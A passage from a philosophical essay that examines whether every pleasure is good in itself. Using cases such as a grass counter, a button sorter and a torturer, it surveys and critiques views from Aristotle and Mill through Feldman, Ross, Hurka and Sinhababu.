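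Crisp then supposes that the angel also offers to alter your desires so that, even if you knew both kinds of pleasure well, you would much prefer the oyster's life and would strongly desire its experiences while you were having them. Crisp thinks an enjoyable experience is one we desire because of how it feels, so on his view this change would make the oyster's life far more enjoyable for you. He says the hedonist must now "bite the bullet" and accept that the oyster's life would be better for you. It would not be better for you as you are now, because you don't have those desires.

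### Four replies

The hedonist can first say that trivial pleasures take up time that could be spent on greater ones. If an hour of counting grass gives a man 3 units of pleasure and an hour with friends would have given him 8, he has missed out on 5. We then call the counting a waste, and may come to think it was worth nothing, when it was worth 3. Heathwood says that hedonists have usually recommended the pleasures of love, learning and art over sensual indulgence because they tend to last longer and do less damage.

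This reply explains why we would advise most people to count less grass, but not our attitude to Rawls's man, who can enjoy nothing else and so gives up no other pleasure. We may still pity him, but pity doesn't imply that his pleasure is worthless. We don't pity a dog for enjoying nothing better than chasing a stick, and few people would say that the dog's joy is worthless because the stick is. The grass counter differs from the dog because he is a mathematician whose gifts seem wasted. That is a reason to wish he could enjoy more things, but not to think he gets nothing out of the one thing he does enjoy.

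The second reply is that repetition bores people. A real grass counter would enjoy the hundredth lawn less than the first, so his life would contain less pleasure than it does in the story. If each lawn gave him half as much pleasure as the one before, starting at 10, the total (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) would never reach 20, even if he lived for ever. But if his pleasure stopped falling at 1 per lawn, the total would grow without limit. Choi thinks some pleasures level off in this way. We may enjoy water less than a new kind of juice, but quenching our thirst keeps giving us some pleasure all our lives.

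According to Choi, Bramble argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) that a purely repeated pleasure adds nothing to how well a life goes as a whole, because it brings nothing qualitatively new. It can still be useful by relaxing us or keeping us going. Bramble thinks many pleasures that seem repetitive are not. For example, we drink coffee in different places and with different people. But Porky's pleasures are all bodily and much alike, and having sex with a cow instead of a pig would add little variety.

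Bramble says that a repeated pleasure adds nothing to a life even if the person feels just as much of it, whereas a bored man feels less pleasure. This protects hedonism from Porky by giving up the claim that every pleasure is good, at least for the person who feels it. Bramble can still say that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes.

Choi quotes Willem van der Deijl's objection that if only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, it is hard to see why only *some* pleasure and pain should matter. The difficulty is clearer with pain, since a toothache makes a woman's life worse even if she has had exactly the same one a thousand times before. Someone who thinks that repeated pleasures stop counting has to explain why repeated pains don't.

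Bramble also argues that Porky's pleasures are weaker than they look. According to Choi, Bramble thinks we overrate pleasures that are sudden, affect one part of the body and need little concentration, because they are easy to notice. Pleasures such as those of learning spread through our whole experience and are harder to notice. Choi objects that people crave sex and drugs more strongly than slower pleasures, which would be odd if sex and drugs were less pleasant. But craving is an unreliable measure of pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that liking and wanting food are separate processes in the brains of rats. Even if Bramble is right that Porky has less pleasure each day, a long enough life can make up the difference.

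The third reply is that we judge these lives by our own tastes. When we imagine being the oyster, we imagine a bored person trapped in a shell. When we imagine Porky, we feel the disgust we would feel in his sty. Crisp similarly says that our judgement about the altered oyster may reflect our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's.

This is certainly partly right, since the pig lover would be as miserable at the opera as we would be in the mud. But Crisp gives a second explanation, that we see creativity and the appreciation of beauty as valuable in themselves, apart from enjoyment. People who see them that way may understand that the oyster is contented, without projecting their own boredom onto it, and still think it is missing something important. A hedonist has to show that they are wrong about creativity, and that is a dispute about whether pleasure is the *only* good.

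Finally, a hedonist can say that we can't imagine very long times. When we try to picture a million years of mild pleasure, we picture something short and dull, so we may prefer Haydn's life because we fail to grasp how much pleasure the longer life contains. This is a reasonable doubt about any judgement concerning 7,700 years, including a hedonist's. But it doesn't help the hedonist with shorter examples. Porky could have more pleasure than we do in a life of ordinary length, if his pleasures are intense enough, and many people will still think that his life is worse.

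### Someone who never tires and has no alternative

A simple example avoids most of these complications. An illness has left a man in a nursing home unable to enjoy anything except sorting buttons into trays. He never tires of it. He isn't in pain, he has no family to visit him, and without the buttons he sits looking at the wall, neither happy nor unhappy. Each evening a nurse mixes the buttons up again, so he achieves nothing. One afternoon she can give him the buttons or leave them in the cupboard, and neither choice will harm or inconvenience anyone.

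Clearly she should give him the buttons, and the obvious reason is that he will enjoy them. They wouldn't take him away from anything better, because he would otherwise be looking at the wall. Boredom isn't a worry either, and we don't have to imagine the pleasure lasting a million years. A critic who says that the pleasure is worthless has to say that it would make no difference to the man if the buttons stayed in the cupboard. This is much harder to believe than the claim that a sadist gains nothing from watching torture, because here we have no wish to deny the man his pleasure.

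The nurse would have a reason to fetch him the buttons even if he had no wish for them until he saw them and forgot them once they were gone, so her reason need not be respect for his wishes. It is sad that he can enjoy nothing else, and if a drug could restore his interest in people and music, she should give it to him. But that is because he would gain more from people and music, which doesn't show that he gains nothing from the buttons.

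### Worth, meaning and degradation

People who object to trivial pleasures often mean that what is enjoyed has no worth, that the life has no meaning, or that the pleasure is degrading. One of these complaints can be justified without the others.

The passenger delights in something worthless, his bus ticket. His life need not lack meaning, since he may also be a devoted father and a good doctor, and liking the number 7 is not degrading. Of the three complaints, only the one about worthless objects directly concerns the value of a pleasure in something pointless. The difference test also works best against this complaint, because the pleasure seems to add a little to his day even though the ticket is worthless.

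A life full of things of great worth can still lack meaning in Wolf's sense, since she thinks the person must also care about them. Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has all the virtues, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that this life would have any value *for her*. Even if he is wrong, a life can have too little pleasure as well as too few worthy objects. A dinner can be pleasant without having any meaning, and perhaps endless stone rolling can too. So if Sisyphus enjoys his task, his life could be meaningless and every hour of his enjoyment still be good.

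Calling a pleasure degrading is a different objection, because it concerns a person's dignity. Heathwood suggests that people who indulge in base pleasures may lead lives that are degraded but no worse *for them*. If the activities are not immoral, he adds, there is probably nothing wrong with the pleasures. Brian Hill, a documentary director whom Law quotes, came to accept that a performer in pornographic films enjoyed her work, but he still wondered "what it's doing to her". His question is about the effects of her work, and a hedonist can share his concern and still think that her enjoyment is good.

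Some degrading pleasures are harder for a hedonist to explain. For example, a rich man might amuse his guests by throwing scraps of food on the floor for a servant to pick up with his teeth, and the servant might be sincerely delighted at being treated like a dog. Most of us would think better of the servant if he were angry. A hedonist can say that anger would help him find another job, but that explanation doesn't apply if he is old and there is no other job.

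The servant's pleasure in being humiliated is closer to pleasure in cruelty than to pleasure in counting grass. If humiliation is bad even when it doesn't hurt, the servant is enjoying something bad, and Moore's argument about delight in evil applies to him, even though the humiliation is his own. A hedonist will deny that the servant is enjoying anything bad, since he feels no pain. Critics who call his pleasure bad must therefore first persuade the hedonist that humiliation can be bad for someone who enjoys it.

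## Views on which a pleasure's value depends on its object

If a critic says that a torturer's delight and the servant's delight in his own humiliation are both bad, a hedonist can fairly ask when pleasure is good. The usual answer is that it depends on what the person is enjoying. Some theories that develop this answer contradict Bentham's claim that every pleasure is good in itself, but others agree with it.

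### Aristotle on pleasures and their activities

Aristotle gives an early version of this view in the tenth book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that some activities are worth choosing, some worth avoiding and some neutral, and that the pleasure of each activity is good, bad or neutral to match. On this view, pleasure in torturing people is bad because torturing people is bad, and pleasure in counting blades of grass is presumably neutral.

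Aristotle thinks we should judge a pleasure by the activity it belongs to, because the two are closely connected. People who enjoy geometry get better at it, because enjoyment sharpens their thinking. Pleasure from another source interferes with an activity, so someone who loves the flute can't follow a discussion while a flute is playing, and theatre audiences eat the most sweets when the acting is poor. He says a pleasure is so close to its activity that people argue about whether the two are the same. We already judge desires by their objects, praising people for desiring noble things and blaming them for desiring bad ones, and he thinks a pleasure is even closer to its activity than a desire is.

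A hedonist can accept these observations and reject the conclusion. If enjoyment makes people better at what they do, a torturer who enjoys his work will be more effective, but that is a bad effect of his pleasure. The comparison with desire doesn't help against Bentham either, because he thought motives were good or bad only through their effects.

Aristotle also suggests that the good person is the right judge of what is pleasant, just as a healthy person judges sweetness better than someone with a fever. On this view, what corrupt people enjoy is pleasant only to them. If this means that the torturer feels no genuine pleasure, he isn't a counterexample to the universal claim. But he is plainly enjoying himself, and that is all a hedonist means by "pleasure".

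### Mill and the quality of pleasures

John Stuart Mill wanted to rank pleasures without giving up hedonism. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he says that we should consider a pleasure's quality as well as its quantity. Fletcher gives the example of one person who reads Plato and another who skims stones. Their pleasures are equally intense (10) and equally long (20), so multiplying intensity by duration gives 200 for each. But if reading Plato has a quality of 3 and skimming stones a quality of 1, the pleasures are worth 600 and 200. Mill's test of quality is to ask people who know both pleasures well which they prefer.

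Moore and the British philosopher F. H. Bradley thought Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures was inconsistent with his hedonism. They argued that if a "higher" pleasure is just a greater one, the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity. If it is better in some other way, then something besides pleasure must be good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

Fletcher answers that Mill's critics confuse what has value with what determines how much value it has. If one person reads Plato without pleasure and another skims stones without pleasure, Mill can say that neither experience has any value, so he doesn't treat reading Plato as a second good alongside pleasure. Similarly, intensity makes a pleasure better without being a separate good.

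This answer succeeds, but Fletcher thinks Mill has a harder problem. Anyone can see why a longer or stronger pleasure would be better, but quality remains "somewhat mysterious". Mill can't justify adding quality just because it gives the answer we wanted about Plato and the stones.

Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, suggests a reading of Mill that makes the quality of pleasures less mysterious. On this reading, a pleasure is higher because its object deserves it. Reading poetry without pleasure has no value and pleasure without poetry has some, but pleasure in poetry has more than either. Hurka points out that the pleasure must be *in* the poetry, so someone who reads a poem unmoved while enjoying a piece of chocolate doesn't have a higher pleasure.

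Other scholars doubt that Mill meant this. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, argues that Mill uses "quality" for any difference other than quantity, as when he says that a gallon of wine differs in quality from a gallon of water, without implying that either is better. Vergara also takes the "value" of a pleasure to mean everything it contributes to a happy life, including its later effects, and so thinks that Mill and Bentham disagreed much less than people suppose.

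Vergara is right about the wine and the water, but Heathwood's reading of Mill fits the text better. Heathwood takes Mill to mean that an intellectual pleasure is better in itself than an equally long and intense bodily one. Mill says that earlier utilitarians defended mental pleasures by citing advantages such as safety and permanence, but could have appealed to the pleasures' intrinsic nature instead.

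If a torturer gets 50 units of pleasure from his victim's pain, and cruel pleasures have a quality of 0.1, his pleasure has a value of 5. That is small but still positive, so Mill's theory is consistent with the claim that every pleasure is good in itself. To contradict that claim, Mill would have to give some pleasures a quality of zero or less, and nothing in his argument requires that.

### Feldman's adjustment for desert

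In *Pleasure and the good life*, Feldman (2004) defends several forms of hedonism against objections from Aristotle, Brentano, Moore, Ross and others. He takes pleasure to be the attitude of being pleased about something, so every pleasure that counts has an object. On one of his theories, desert-adjusted hedonism, a pleasure's value depends on whether its object "deserves, to some degree, to be an object of pleasure" (quoted in Law).

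On such a view, we can calculate a pleasure's value by multiplying its amount by a score for how far its object deserves pleasure. Suppose a friend's recovery from illness scores 1 and counting grass scores 0.5. Then 10 units of pleasure in the recovery are worth 10, and 10 units of pleasure in counting grass are worth 5.

The result for the torturer depends on how low the scores can go. If the lowest possible score is 0.1, his 50 units are worth 5, just as they were for Mill. If it is 0, they are worth nothing. If scores can be negative and his object's score is −0.5, they are worth −25, and twice as much pleasure would be worth −50. A negative score therefore explains Moore's judgement that the greater the delight in cruelty, the worse things are, whereas with a score of 0 the amount of delight would make no difference.

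According to Law, Feldman only wants to show that this is one form hedonism can take, and defends it only to a limited extent. Feldman's main argument for it is that, with suitable assumptions about what deserves pleasure, the theory agrees with our firmest judgements about which lives are good. For example, it allows us to say that Porky's life in the pigsty is not good. But Fletcher thought much the same defence insufficient for Mill. If we choose the scores to fit our judgement that cruel pleasure is bad, the theory can't also be evidence for that judgement.

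Some critics doubt that the theory is hedonism. A reviewer of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* thinks that the guiding idea of hedonism is lost once we adjust the value of pleasures by how appropriate they are to their objects. Feldman can reply that the object is part of the pleasure, so the adjustment doesn't bring in anything from outside. The reply has some force, because being pleased about a friend's recovery is a different attitude from being pleased about a stranger's pain. But the dispute is mainly about the word "hedonism". Whatever we call the theory, if a pleasure's adjusted value can be zero or negative, some pleasures are not good.

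### Enjoyment of something good

Other philosophers think that pleasure and worth are both ingredients of a good life, and that neither benefits us much without the other. Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that hedonists and their opponents each had only half of the truth. Robert Adams holds that a good life consists in "enjoyment of the excellent". Shelly Kagan has explored the view that people are well off if and only if their lives contain objective goods, such as knowledge or achievement, and they take pleasure in them. These are theories of welfare, so they bear only on whether the torturer's pleasure benefits *him*.

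Law describes Adams's view as almost a mirror image of Feldman's. Adams holds that excellent activity is good provided that we enjoy it, while Feldman holds that enjoyment is good provided that its object is excellent. On both views, a person who enjoys torture gets no benefit from it. Adams says malicious enjoyment doesn't contribute to our good at all and may even make our lives worse.

In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard calls this the joint necessity model, because something benefits a person only if it is both good and enjoyed. The simplest way to calculate the benefit is to multiply how good the thing is by how much the person enjoys it, so the benefit is zero if either amount is zero.

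Harmless pleasures are an obvious problem for the model. Woodard takes an example from the British philosopher Brad Hooker, in which a man called Ajay already has some success in worthwhile projects. He then discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed, or starts to have especially pleasant dreams. Hooker thinks Ajay is clearly a little better off, though neither the drink nor the dreams are an achievement.

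One can reply that Ajay is enjoying something good after all. Adams thinks that people who enjoy physical pleasure are normally enjoying healthy life, which he counts as an excellence, and Kagan suggests that every sensory pleasure may be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. But Delaney (2018), in *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being*, finds it hard to see how a massage promotes health. The reply also doesn't cover non-sensory pleasures, such as the pleasure of counting grains of sand, which is Woodard's example.

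Delaney also considers multiplying the amount of pleasure by its object's score plus 1, so that pleasure in a neutral object, which scores 0, counts in full. But this has an awkward result for mildly bad objects. Suppose a colleague's brief embarrassment scores −0.5 and a victim's torture scores −2. Adding 1 gives 0.5 and −1, so gloating over the torture would be bad for the person who gloats, but gloating over the embarrassment would be good for him. Some people will accept this, but they then concede that many cruel pleasures benefit us.

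Woodard himself suggests that worth could increase the benefit of a pleasure without being necessary for it. Enjoying a worthless thing would then do us some good, but less than enjoying a good thing. This accounts for Ajay and the sand counter, but someone who adopts it still has to decide whether the torturer also gets some benefit from enjoying cruelty.

Weighting a pleasure by the worth of its object also causes a problem when no object is worthless. Woodard quotes an example of Heathwood's in which we want to reward a friend with a concert. She would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, but on a certain theory his music is more worthy of enjoyment than hers. Suppose that she would get 50 units of pleasure from Madonna, whose music has a worth of 0.3, and 20 from Davis, whose music has a worth of 1. Multiplying pleasure by worth gives 15 for Madonna and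 20 for Davis, so on this theory we should send her to hear Davis. Heathwood thinks this is clearly not the way to benefit a friend, and it is hard to disagree. Woodard replies that a theory can avoid this result by giving more weight to enjoyment than to worth. But the more weight enjoyment has, the harder it is to say that the torturer gains nothing.

Hurka thinks these theories can seem to combine pleasure and worth only because their defenders overlook the difference between pleasure in chocolate and pleasure in poetry. The reader's attitude adds value to reading poetry because it *fits* the poem, and pleasure as such doesn't have that property. Pain can have it, as when we feel compassion for someone who is suffering. Hurka says that if we also think Ajay's drink does him some good, we should simply add pleasure as such to the list of good things.

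This is the simplest solution to the problem of harmless pleasures, and many people who reject hedonism accept it. On the view in *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker 2015), for instance, pleasure is one of several basic benefits, even though satisfying a desire to count blades of grass seems to be no benefit in itself. But if pleasure as such is good, the torturer's pleasure is good in that respect too, because it is as much a pleasure as Ajay's, whatever else is wrong with it.

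### Pleasure that is good unless something prevents it

W. D. Ross's view avoids this result. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he treats pleasure somewhat as he treats promises. We ought to keep a promise unless something more important stands in the way, and a pleasure is good unless the person does not deserve it or it comes from a bad disposition, such as cruelty or lust.

On the joint necessity model, Adams and Kagan count a pleasure as a benefit only if its object is good, but Ross presumes that a pleasure is good unless something is wrong with it. On his view, the pleasures of the passenger with the bus ticket and the man who sorts buttons are good, although their objects are worthless. Ross thinks animals' pleasures are simply good, because animals can't be wicked and can't deserve or fail to deserve pleasure. He denies that the torturer's pleasure is good, and he thinks most of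 us would call it bad.

The torturer's cruelty prevents his pleasure from being good, rather than outweighing its goodness. This matters because, if pleasure in cruelty isn't good, the pleasure of even the largest crowd at the Roman games couldn't make up for one victim's torment.

Ross's condition about cruelty is easier to defend than his condition about desert. Cruelty is part of the torturer's pleasure, since he is delighted that someone is in pain. But two people can enjoy the same wine in the same way even if one deserves it less because of something he did twenty years ago. On the strict view of intrinsic value, which ignores a thing's relations to other things, their pleasures are equally good, and only the situation in which he enjoys the wine is worse. This argument doesn't apply to cruelty, so a critic of the universal claim can accept what Ross says about cruelty and reject what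 he says about desert.

A hedonist will ask why cruelty prevents a pleasure from being good when, say, stupidity doesn't. Ross answers that thoughtful people believe this when they consider such cases. That may be enough if we trust those beliefs, but they are the same evidence that Smart tried to explain away.

### Good parts in bad wholes

One can also say that the torturer's pleasure is good but that a whole containing it is bad. Moore's principle of organic unities, which says that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, makes this easier to see. In *The Ideal*, Moore uses the principle to explain how the same emotion can be part of both the best and the worst things. Delight, for example, is very good when taken in a friend's virtues and very bad when taken in his agony.

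Suppose the bare feeling of pleasure is worth +5, and its combination with the thought of the victim's pain adds −30. The torturer's whole state of mind is then worth −25. Moore calls bad wholes that contain something good "mixed evils", though he doubts that the bare feeling in cruelty is good enough to make cruelty one of them.

In 1889, Franz Brentano held that emotions, like judgements, can be correct or incorrect. It is incorrect to love what is bad, just as it is incorrect to believe what is false. He thought that for a thing to be good is for it to be correct to love it. Pleasure in the bad is an incorrect emotion, and Brentano thought it bad overall. But he seems also to have thought that it isn't *purely* bad, because considered merely as pleasure it is still good.

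In *The Defeat of Good and Evil* (1968), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguishes balancing off from defeat, two ways in which a good thing can fail to make a situation good. Suppose that at a picnic the food is worth +10 and a wasp sting is worth −15, for a total of −5. The sting balances off the food's goodness, but the food still helps, since the picnic would have been worth −15 without it. By contrast, if the torturer's pleasure makes things no better, or makes them worse, the bad whole it belongs to has defeated its goodness.

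Defeat therefore explains why we might think that a torturer's enjoyment is no consolation. But a defeated good is still good, so Chisholm can say that the torturer's being pleased is good, while his being pleased *that his victim is in pain* is bad. The second is a larger state of affairs that includes the first, not a bad version of it.

Bentham wrote that the wretched pleasure of malice is good "taken by itself", and Chisholm can agree. They disagree about the value of a whole that includes the pleasure, because Bentham adds the values of pleasures and pains together, while Chisholm denies that we can find the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts. So defeat, like Moore's argument about cruelty, refutes the claim that every pleasure is good in itself only if "a pleasure" means the whole state of being pleased about something.

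### The rule that loving evil is evil

In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Hurka turns Brentano's idea into a set of rules. He starts from basic goods and evils, such as pleasure, knowledge and pain, and adds four principles. It is good to love what is good and to hate what is evil, and it is evil to love what is evil and to hate what is good. "Loving" covers desiring, pursuing and taking pleasure in a thing for its own sake. On this view, malice is a vice because it is love of an evil, and compassion is a virtue because it is hatred of one.

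Someone who enjoys reading poetry only because it will impress a possible lover doesn't love it for its own sake, and so doesn't have the fitting attitude to it. Similarly, a torturer paid by the hour may be delighted when his victim holds out until evening, but only because of the money. He is callous, which Hurka also counts as a vice, but he doesn't love his victim's pain. By contrast, a man who delights in torture he only imagines already loves an evil. This fits Hurka's view that an attitude can be good even when its object doesn't exist. His example is Aristotle, who may have taken pleasure in what he wrongly believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. Hurka thinks this pleasure was still good.

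Hurka adds that an attitude to an evil is always less evil than the evil itself. Someone's agony is worse than someone else's being glad of it. So if the victim's pain is −100, the torturer's love of it might be −75. Hurka also thinks it plausible that pleasure as such is good, so presumably the torturer's 50 units of pleasure count as good too, which leaves his state of mind at −25.

This works less well when the pain is slight and the pleasure is great. Suppose a sadist gets 50 units of pleasure from seeing a stranger stub his toe, and the stranger's pain is only −5. The sadist's love of the pain must be less evil than the pain itself, so it subtracts less than 5. His state of mind is then worth more than +45, and the total including the stranger's pain is more than +40. One can avoid this result by giving up the rule that an attitude is less evil than its object, or by denying that malicious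 pleasure is good even as pleasure. But many people think glee over a stubbed toe is trivial and may not mind the result.

### Pleasure as a mistaken perception

Szutta, Sikora and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonism reconsidered — again*, argue that pleasure is a way of being aware of something good, as the pain of a broken leg is a way of being aware that something is wrong. When we are pleased to see an old friend, the pleasure presents the friend as dear to us. They compare pleasure to a treasure map, which would be useless if there were no treasure and whose value therefore depends on the treasure's value.

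Szutta and colleagues argue that if pleasure is always awareness of something good, pleasure can't be the only good thing. Otherwise, each pleasure would be awareness of another pleasure, that one of a third, and so on without end. They leave open whether pleasure has non-instrumental value, and they don't discuss cruelty in detail.

Szutta and colleagues say that pleasure, like our senses, can mislead us. On this theory, a torturer's pleasure presents his victim's agony as good when it isn't.

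This explains well what is wrong with the torturer's attitude, but not why his pleasure is bad in itself. A mirage in an empty desert is also a false appearance, and nobody thinks the world is worse for it. Most false appearances are bad because they mislead people. The torturer's may well do that, but that is an effect, and hedonists already condemn the effects of cruelty. To conclude that the pleasure itself is bad, we would have to add that perceiving evil as good is bad in itself, which is very close to Hurka's rule.

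Szutta and colleagues face a similar difficulty with a man who is happy only because he wrongly thinks that he has saved the world and has real friends. They argue that he would usually be better off knowing the truth and being unhappy, because he could then try to improve his life, but they make an exception for hopeless cases. The old man who dies happily while thinking about a famine can't improve anything, so their argument gives no reason to think he would have been better off without his delight.

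### One torturer and one grass counter

The table applies each view to a torturer who gets 50 units of pleasure from a victim whose pain is −100, and to a harmless man who gets 10 units of pleasure from counting grass. All the numbers are illustrative. I assume that Mill gives cruel pleasure a quality of 0.1 and grass counting a quality of 0.5, and that Feldman's scores for them are −0.5 and 0.5. For Adams and Kagan, the numbers represent how much each person benefits.

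| View | Torturer's pleasure | Extra for his attitude or for the whole | Total, with the victim's −100 | Grass counter's pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | +50 | none | −50 | +10 |
| Aristotle | −50 | none | −150 | 0 |
| Mill | +5 | none | −95 | +5 |
| Feldman | −25 | none | −125 | +5 |
| Adams and Kagan | 0 | none | −100 | 0, or a little |
| Ross | 0 or worse | none | −100 or worse | +10 |
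| Moore | +5 at most | −30 | −125 | +1 |
| Brentano and Hurka | +50 | −75 | −125 | +10 |
| Chisholm | +50 | −75 | −125 | +10 |
| Szutta and colleagues | left open | left open | left open | left open |

On these numbers, Feldman, Moore, Brentano, Hurka and Chisholm all give a total of −125. They would all prefer that the torturer had felt nothing, which would have made the total −100. But they disagree about whether his pleasure is good, and the difference test can't settle this because it compares only totals.

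A critic who persuades us that the torturer's delight makes things worse has refuted Bentham's way of adding up value, but not his claim that the delight is good in itself. To refute that claim, the critic must also show that a pleasure's value can change with its circumstances. Ross thinks it can, but Chisholm assumes that a pleasure has the same value wherever it occurs.

### Where the standard of worth comes from

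All of these views need a standard for which things are worth enjoying, and it can't simply be how much pleasure the things give. Suppose we say that poetry is worth more than pushpin, a children's game, because poetry gives people more pleasure. If a reader gets 10 units of pleasure from a poem and a child gets 10 from pushpin, counting the reader's 10 as more because other people enjoy poetry would count those people's pleasure twice.

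Mill ranks pleasures by the preferences of experienced judges rather than by a separate list of worthy things. But some judges who have tried both cruelty and kindness will prefer cruelty, and if we exclude them because their taste is corrupt, we are already relying on a standard of worth. Aristotle's appeal to the good person has the same problem, because we can't recognise that person without knowing which activities are good.

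The problem is much less serious for cruelty than for poetry, because hedonists already agree that pain is bad. One could accept Hurka's rules while holding that pleasure and pain are the only basic good and evil. Being pleased by other people's pleasure would then be good, being pleased by their pain would be bad, and being pleased by a bus ticket would be neither. A hedonist who rejects this view can't object that its standard is mysterious, and has to explain why attitudes to good and evil are not themselves good or evil.

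For trivial pleasures, the critic must also claim that pleasure in a worthless thing is worthless. Multiplying the pleasure by its object's value, zero, gives that result. But multiplying is only a decision about arithmetic, and Ross's view shows that someone can condemn cruel pleasure without making it. The example of the man who sorts buttons is a strong reason against multiplying. If an hour with the buttons benefits him, then a pleasure doesn't need a worthy object to be good, and Aristotle, Adams and Kagan are mistaken about this unless they can find something excellent in sorting buttons.

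Someone who believes that the button sorter benefits and that the torturer's delight is bad can therefore accept either Ross's view or Hurka's. On Ross's view, pleasure is good by default but loses its goodness when the person is enjoying an evil. On Hurka's, pleasure is always good as pleasure, but when the person is malicious, a separate evil outweighs it. The two views usually agree, but they differ about the guard who drugs the murderer's tea so that he no longer enjoys remembering his crimes. On Hurka's view the guard destroys something good along with something worse, while on Ross's there was nothing good in the murderer's enjoyment to destroy.

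## Whether the feel of pleasure shows that every pleasure is good

The murderer who spends his evenings remembering his crimes would say that it feels good. Some hedonists think this is enough to show that the guard who drugs his tea destroys something good. They hold that the goodness of pleasure is a real feature of experience, and that we know about it because we know what pleasure feels like. This view, hedonic value realism, gives them an argument for the universal claim that doesn't start from anyone's verdict on torturers or imaginary universes:

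1. A person who attends to a pleasure they are having can tell that it is good.
2. What they find good is how it feels.
3. A cruel pleasure feels good in the same way.
4. So a cruel pleasure is good too.

Many philosophers think the feeling of pleasure shows only that an experience is pleasant, and leaves open whether pleasant experiences are worth having. Even if realists are right that someone enjoying a ripe peach learns that something good is happening, it would take further argument to show that a murderer's pleasure in killing is also good.

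### What realists say about cruel pleasure

Goldstein (1979), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*, makes goodness part of what "pleasant" means. He defines a pleasant experience as one whose quality gives us some reason to want it, so a pleasure with nothing good in it is as impossible as a four-sided triangle. Broad, however, thought malice was bad because of its pleasantness. Goldstein replies that a situation can be bad while the pleasure in it is good. For example, it is bad to laugh at a friend who has bungled something, even though the laughing is nice.

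Goldstein thinks we condemn malicious pleasure partly because it reveals what the person wants. A father who wanted his son to die young would have an evil wish whether or not he enjoyed the thought. We also condemn it because malicious people profit from their malice, getting something nice when they deserve punishment. This is why we hate it when someone we are arguing with enjoys making us miserable. Goldstein adds that this second reason makes sense only if the pleasure is good, because nobody can profit from something worthless. The goodness of pleasure is also why we don't punish people by serving them delicious meals.

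This improves on Smart's story about cheese because it explains why more delight seems worse. The greater the delight, the more the malicious person gains without deserving it. But it shows at most that the pleasure is good for the person who feels it. It also relies on the belief that wicked people don't deserve to enjoy themselves, a moral intuition like the ones that hedonists ask us to distrust. And a villain who enjoys the sunshine also gets something he doesn't deserve, yet few people find his enjoyment vile. Goldstein can answer that the villain isn't profiting *from his wickedness*. But then the difference depends on what he is enjoying, as the critics say, though Goldstein would still put the badness in the situation and not in the pleasure.

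The British philosopher Sprigge, in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, identifies intrinsic value with pleasure. (The title means "Does intrinsic value exist only in experience?") He argues that anyone who fully grasps that something has real value must to some degree want it to exist, and he thinks only pleasure passes this test. He thinks other people's pleasure passes it too, and that we care less about theirs partly because we only half believe it is real.

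Sprigge admits that he finds wicked pleasures "somewhat disturbing", such as that of a concentration camp guard who relaxes while prisoners condemned to death play beautiful music. He replies that the guard's character is ugly, like the hidden portrait of Dorian Gray, and that we can't separate the pleasure from the man when we react to it. He also says that the right way to reproach cruel people is to persuade them that their victims' sorrows far outweigh the value of their pleasure, which concedes that the pleasure has some value. He suggests that its appeal may lie in the sense of power, which people can enjoy in less harmful ways.

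The guard may enjoy only the music and be callous about the players, so he isn't a clear case of cruel pleasure. But suppose he enjoys the thought that the violinist will be dead by morning. On Sprigge's test, if we imagine this enjoyment vividly, we should feel some wish for it to continue. Most people would want it to stop, and imagining it more vividly would strengthen that wish. Sprigge could say that our horror hides a slight attraction, much as he says that ascetics find the thought of some pleasures so painful that the pain overpowers the appeal. That may be true of some ascetics, but if he explains away every failure to feel attracted, we can't use his test to find out whether cruel pleasure is good.

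Rawlette (2016) thinks that pleasures are instances of value, not signs of it, and that we get our idea of intrinsic goodness from feeling them. If so, the guard's enjoyment is an instance of goodness like any other. In *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, Rawlette (2008) argued that anyone who aims at less than the greatest balance of good over bad experience is arbitrarily ignoring some of it. She also argued that our intuitions fit the practice of hedonistic utilitarianism better than people usually think. This fit may help answer the charge that hedonists would build bigger amphitheatres. It helps less with the old man who dies delighted by news of a famine, because his case raises no question about what anyone should do.

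Moen (2016), in *An Argument for Hedonism*, argues first that pleasure is intrinsically valuable, and then that nothing else is. The first claim could mean that every pleasure is intrinsically valuable, or only that pleasure in general is, just as "bread is nourishing" is true even if the odd mouldy loaf isn't. Moen defends the claim by answering common objections to it. But to show that every pleasure is intrinsically valuable, he has to defend the first meaning, because a defence of pleasure in general leaves cruel pleasures as possible exceptions.

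### Sinhababu's argument from moral disagreement

Why should we trust the feel of a pleasure when it conflicts with our conviction that the pleasure is vile? Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, offers a reason. He agrees that hedonism is counterintuitive, and argues that we should give up the intuitions. He starts with an argument for giving up all moral beliefs:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
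2. People disagree widely about morality.
3. Where many people are wrong about a subject, the only beliefs about it worth keeping are those that come from reliable processes.
4. If many people are wrong about morality, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
5. So many people are wrong about morality (from 1 and 2).
6. So we should keep only those moral beliefs that come from reliable processes (from 3 and 5).
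7. So no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable (from 4 and 5).
8. So we should give up all our moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

The first premise assumes that moral claims are objectively true or false. To support the second, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. The poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. He also cites slavery, genocide and the treatment of animals. Some of these disagreements seem to be about facts, but he thinks the factual beliefs are often excuses. For example, people who already believe that one race should rule another will easily believe that the other race is less intelligent.

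The third premise is a rule that sensible people already follow in other areas. For example, investors disagree so much about which shares will do best that we should have no opinion unless we have an unusually good source, such as inside information.

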